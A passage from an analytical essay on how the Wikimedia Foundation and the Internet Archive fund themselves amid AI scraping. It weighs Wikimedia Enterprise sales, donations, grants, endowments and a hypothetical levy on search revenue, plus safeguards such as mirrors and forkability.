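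Not all of this traffic is deliberate. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides from July 2025, notes that several teams at one large company may each copy the same data without knowing about the others. Some critics think the Foundation shares the blame. Commenting on a reprint of the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which puts little strain on the servers, but that the Foundation had offered no public bulk download of its media files for more than a decade, so developers who wanted the pictures had to request them one by one. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material available in bulk, because their operators prefer a single tool that works on every website. Both explanations are plausible, and better bulk downloads would reduce traffic only from developers willing to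 use them.

None of these reports gives the total cost in dollars. One identifiable part is a $1.0 million grant from the Wikimedia Endowment, a separate fund, to protect the Foundation's systems from scrapers, equal to about half a per cent of the Foundation's yearly spending. Crawlers may burden small museums and libraries more heavily. The Engelberg Center at New York University studied bot traffic at such institutions and promised them anonymity, partly because some were embarrassed by how little equipment they had for understanding the traffic.

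### Selling access to free content

Anyone, including AI companies, may copy Wikipedia for free. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, sells fast, bulk delivery of articles and updates in a form that software can easily use, with a contract that guarantees the service. A company has good reason to pay if it wants to show a mountain's new height within an hour of an editor changing it. Smaller users can get a free version.

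The Wikimedia Foundation has announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the recent customers of its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, and Google has bought the service for years, according to Observer. The service had 16 paying customers in June 2026. The Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report* (2026) puts revenue for the year at $13.1 million, up 58%, and profit at $7.4 million. That revenue averages about $800,000 per customer, though a few large contracts probably account for much of it. Enterprise brought in 5.3% of the Foundation's income.

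The arrangement also reduces scraping, since a customer with a fast official feed has less need to crawl the site. But the Foundation can't make anyone buy the feed, so a company can still take the free text and leave donors to pay for the servers.

### Can Wikipedia afford to lose its AI customers?

If Wikipedia depended on AI companies for money, it would be a less convincing check on them. The companies couldn't simply order a change to an article, because volunteers control the text and the edit history would show the change. A more likely danger is that the Wikimedia Foundation would hesitate to criticise a large customer or publish research that embarrassed that customer.

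The Foundation could currently manage without any income from Enterprise. Its other income last year was $232.4 million, more than it spent, although unusually high investment income helped. Its policy limits Enterprise to 30% of total income. If other income stayed the same, Enterprise could grow to about $100 million, more than seven times its current size, before reaching that limit.

Suppose it did reach 30%, and every customer then left at once. If the Foundation had been spending all its income, it would be short by 30% of its costs each month, and reserves of 16.4 months would last

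16.4 / 0.3 ≈ 55 months,

or about four and a half years. The Internet Archive's cash at the end of 2024 would cover a shortfall of the same proportion for only a year. A limit on any one kind of income protects a maintainer much better when it comes with large reserves.

The policy is weakened by letting customers ask to remain anonymous. The Foundation's board hears about large or risky contracts in advance, but a reader who uses Wikipedia to check a chatbot may not know whether the chatbot's owner is a customer. The Foundation harshly criticised OpenAI in October 2026, but that doesn't show how it would treat a customer, because OpenAI isn't one of its data-access partners, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. Publishing the name of every AI company that pays, and roughly how much, would help more than any assurance of independence.

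### Donations, grants and endowments

**Donations** from many people leave a maintainer most independent, because no single donor matters much. The Internet Archive has hundreds of thousands of donors and nine channels for raising money, according to *The Case for Crowdfunding at Scale* (Internet Archive, 2026). But small donations are expensive to collect. The Wikimedia Foundation spends about $25 million on fundraising, which is 11.6% of its budget and more than the Internet Archive's total spending. Wikipedia also asks for donations on its own pages, and *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) warns that fewer visits mean fewer donors.

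**Paid access** would raise the most money from the companies that take the most material. Companies can pay through contracts like Enterprise's, and Cloudflare lets websites charge crawlers for entry, an idea Creative Commons has said it supports. But a website may also end up charging archives and researchers. Noroozian and colleagues also point out that much open material has no single owner who could collect the payment.

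**Grants** can pay for large projects but tend to end after a few years. An organization with many funders can also still depend on a few of them. Grantable's *Internet Archive* lists 110 grantmakers that gave the Archive $9.3 million between 2020 and 2025, but two of them, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Mellon Foundation, gave about 60% of the money. Government grants are often larger, but they are open to the same political pressure as a national library's budget.

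**An endowment** is a fund that a maintainer invests and never spends down. The Wikimedia Endowment had net assets of $169.4 million in June 2025, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Highlights from the Wikimedia Endowment’s fiscal year 2024-2025 audit report* (2026). It aims to spend 4% of its average value each year, including its share of running costs, and in 2025–26 this left $3.5 million for the projects. No customer or minister can take that money away, but the fund has to be enormous to support a whole organisation. At a 4% rate, the Internet Archive would need

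$23.5 million / 0.04 ≈ $588 million,

and the Wikimedia Foundation would need about $5.4 billion. The Endowment raised $17.4 million in 2025–26. An endowment of realistic size could still keep a basic service running through a crisis, or pay another organisation to take the collection over.

### What a small levy would raise

A levy would make AI companies pay whether or not they wanted a contract. As a precedent, many European countries add a small charge to phones and blank disks to compensate artists for private copying.

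Take a levy of 0.01%, or one cent on every $100, on Google's revenue from search, where it now shows AI Overviews. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $198.1 billion from search in 2024. The levy would have raised

$198.1 billion × 0.0001 ≈ $19.8 million,

or 84% of what the Internet Archive spent that year. A rate of 0.012% would have covered all of it, and about 0.12% would have paid for the Archive and the Wikimedia Foundation together. Google would hardly notice sums like these.

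Deciding which revenue the levy should cover would be harder than affording it. Search revenue comes mostly from advertisements, many of them on pages with no AI answer. A levy only on AI subscriptions would miss AI Overviews, and companies would move their revenue to whichever products the law left out. It would be simpler to levy a broad range of revenue at a very low rate.

Deciding who distributes the money would be harder. A government that chose the recipients each year could punish an archive for keeping embarrassing pages. Publishers would want a share, and might argue that paying the Archive rewards it for copying their work. AI companies might treat the levy as permission to crawl as much as they like. An independent board with fixed terms and a published formula would reduce the risk of political punishment, and the law could state that paying the levy doesn't grant any right to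 copy.

An archive that got 84% of its income from one levy would also depend heavily on whoever could repeal it. If the Archive applied Wikimedia's 30% limit to levy money, it could have taken about $7 million towards its 2024 spending. A levy of less than 0.004% on Google's search revenue would raise that much. The Archive could survive losing this amount, which is nearly equal to the cash it had left at the end of the year.

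### Safeguards against a bad maintainer

Having several funders helps only if they are independent of one another. Ten foundations that all invest in the same technology shares may cut their grants in the same year if those shares fall. A maintainer could publish the share of its income that comes from each large funder and the maximum share it will accept from any one.

**Copies in several jurisdictions** protect a collection from any one country's courts and politicians, if a separate organisation runs each copy. In 2016, after the US election, the Internet Archive announced plans for a copy in Canada. The Wayback Machine holds roughly 100,000 terabytes, so at $20 a terabyte (a guess), the disks for a second copy would cost about $2 million, before any servers, electricity or staff. The host abroad also needs a legal right to show the pages, or few people will be able to use the copy.

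**Published removal decisions** let outsiders see what a maintainer has removed and why. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly reports how many requests to remove or change content it receives and how many it grants. The CIA gave no reason for removing the Factbook and announced the closure on the day it happened. US law requires federal agencies to give adequate notice before ending an important information product. Whether or not this requirement applies to the CIA, a fixed notice period, such as 90 days, would give libraries time to copy everything before it disappears.

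The right to take over a collection matters most if its maintainer fails or can no longer be trusted. Wikimedia's principles allow anyone to copy its projects and run them elsewhere. In 2002 a group of Spanish-speaking editors did this, partly because they feared Wikipedia would carry advertising. HaeB thinks the possibility of another such departure is a major reason Wikipedia still has no advertising.

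Copying everything is hard in practice. Since July 2026, programs that download Wikimedia's bulk files have had to identify themselves (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026), which is a minor inconvenience. The media files are a bigger obstacle, because in April 2025 the Foundation asked automated users to download them at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that rate, one copy of the 144 million files would take more than four years if they average 3 megabytes each, which is a guess. Anyone planning to take over in an emergency would need the files beforehand.

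Copyright is a bigger obstacle to taking over the Internet Archive than download speed. Most of the pages in the Wayback Machine belong to other people, so a new maintainer couldn't rely on a free licence, as a new maintainer of Wikipedia could. If an American charity closes, its assets must go to another charitable purpose, but the law doesn't guarantee that the next owner will keep the archive open to the public. The Archive could name a successor in advance, give it a full copy, and have it practise restoring the service. The successor would also need money set aside, since running the Archive costs about $2 million a month.
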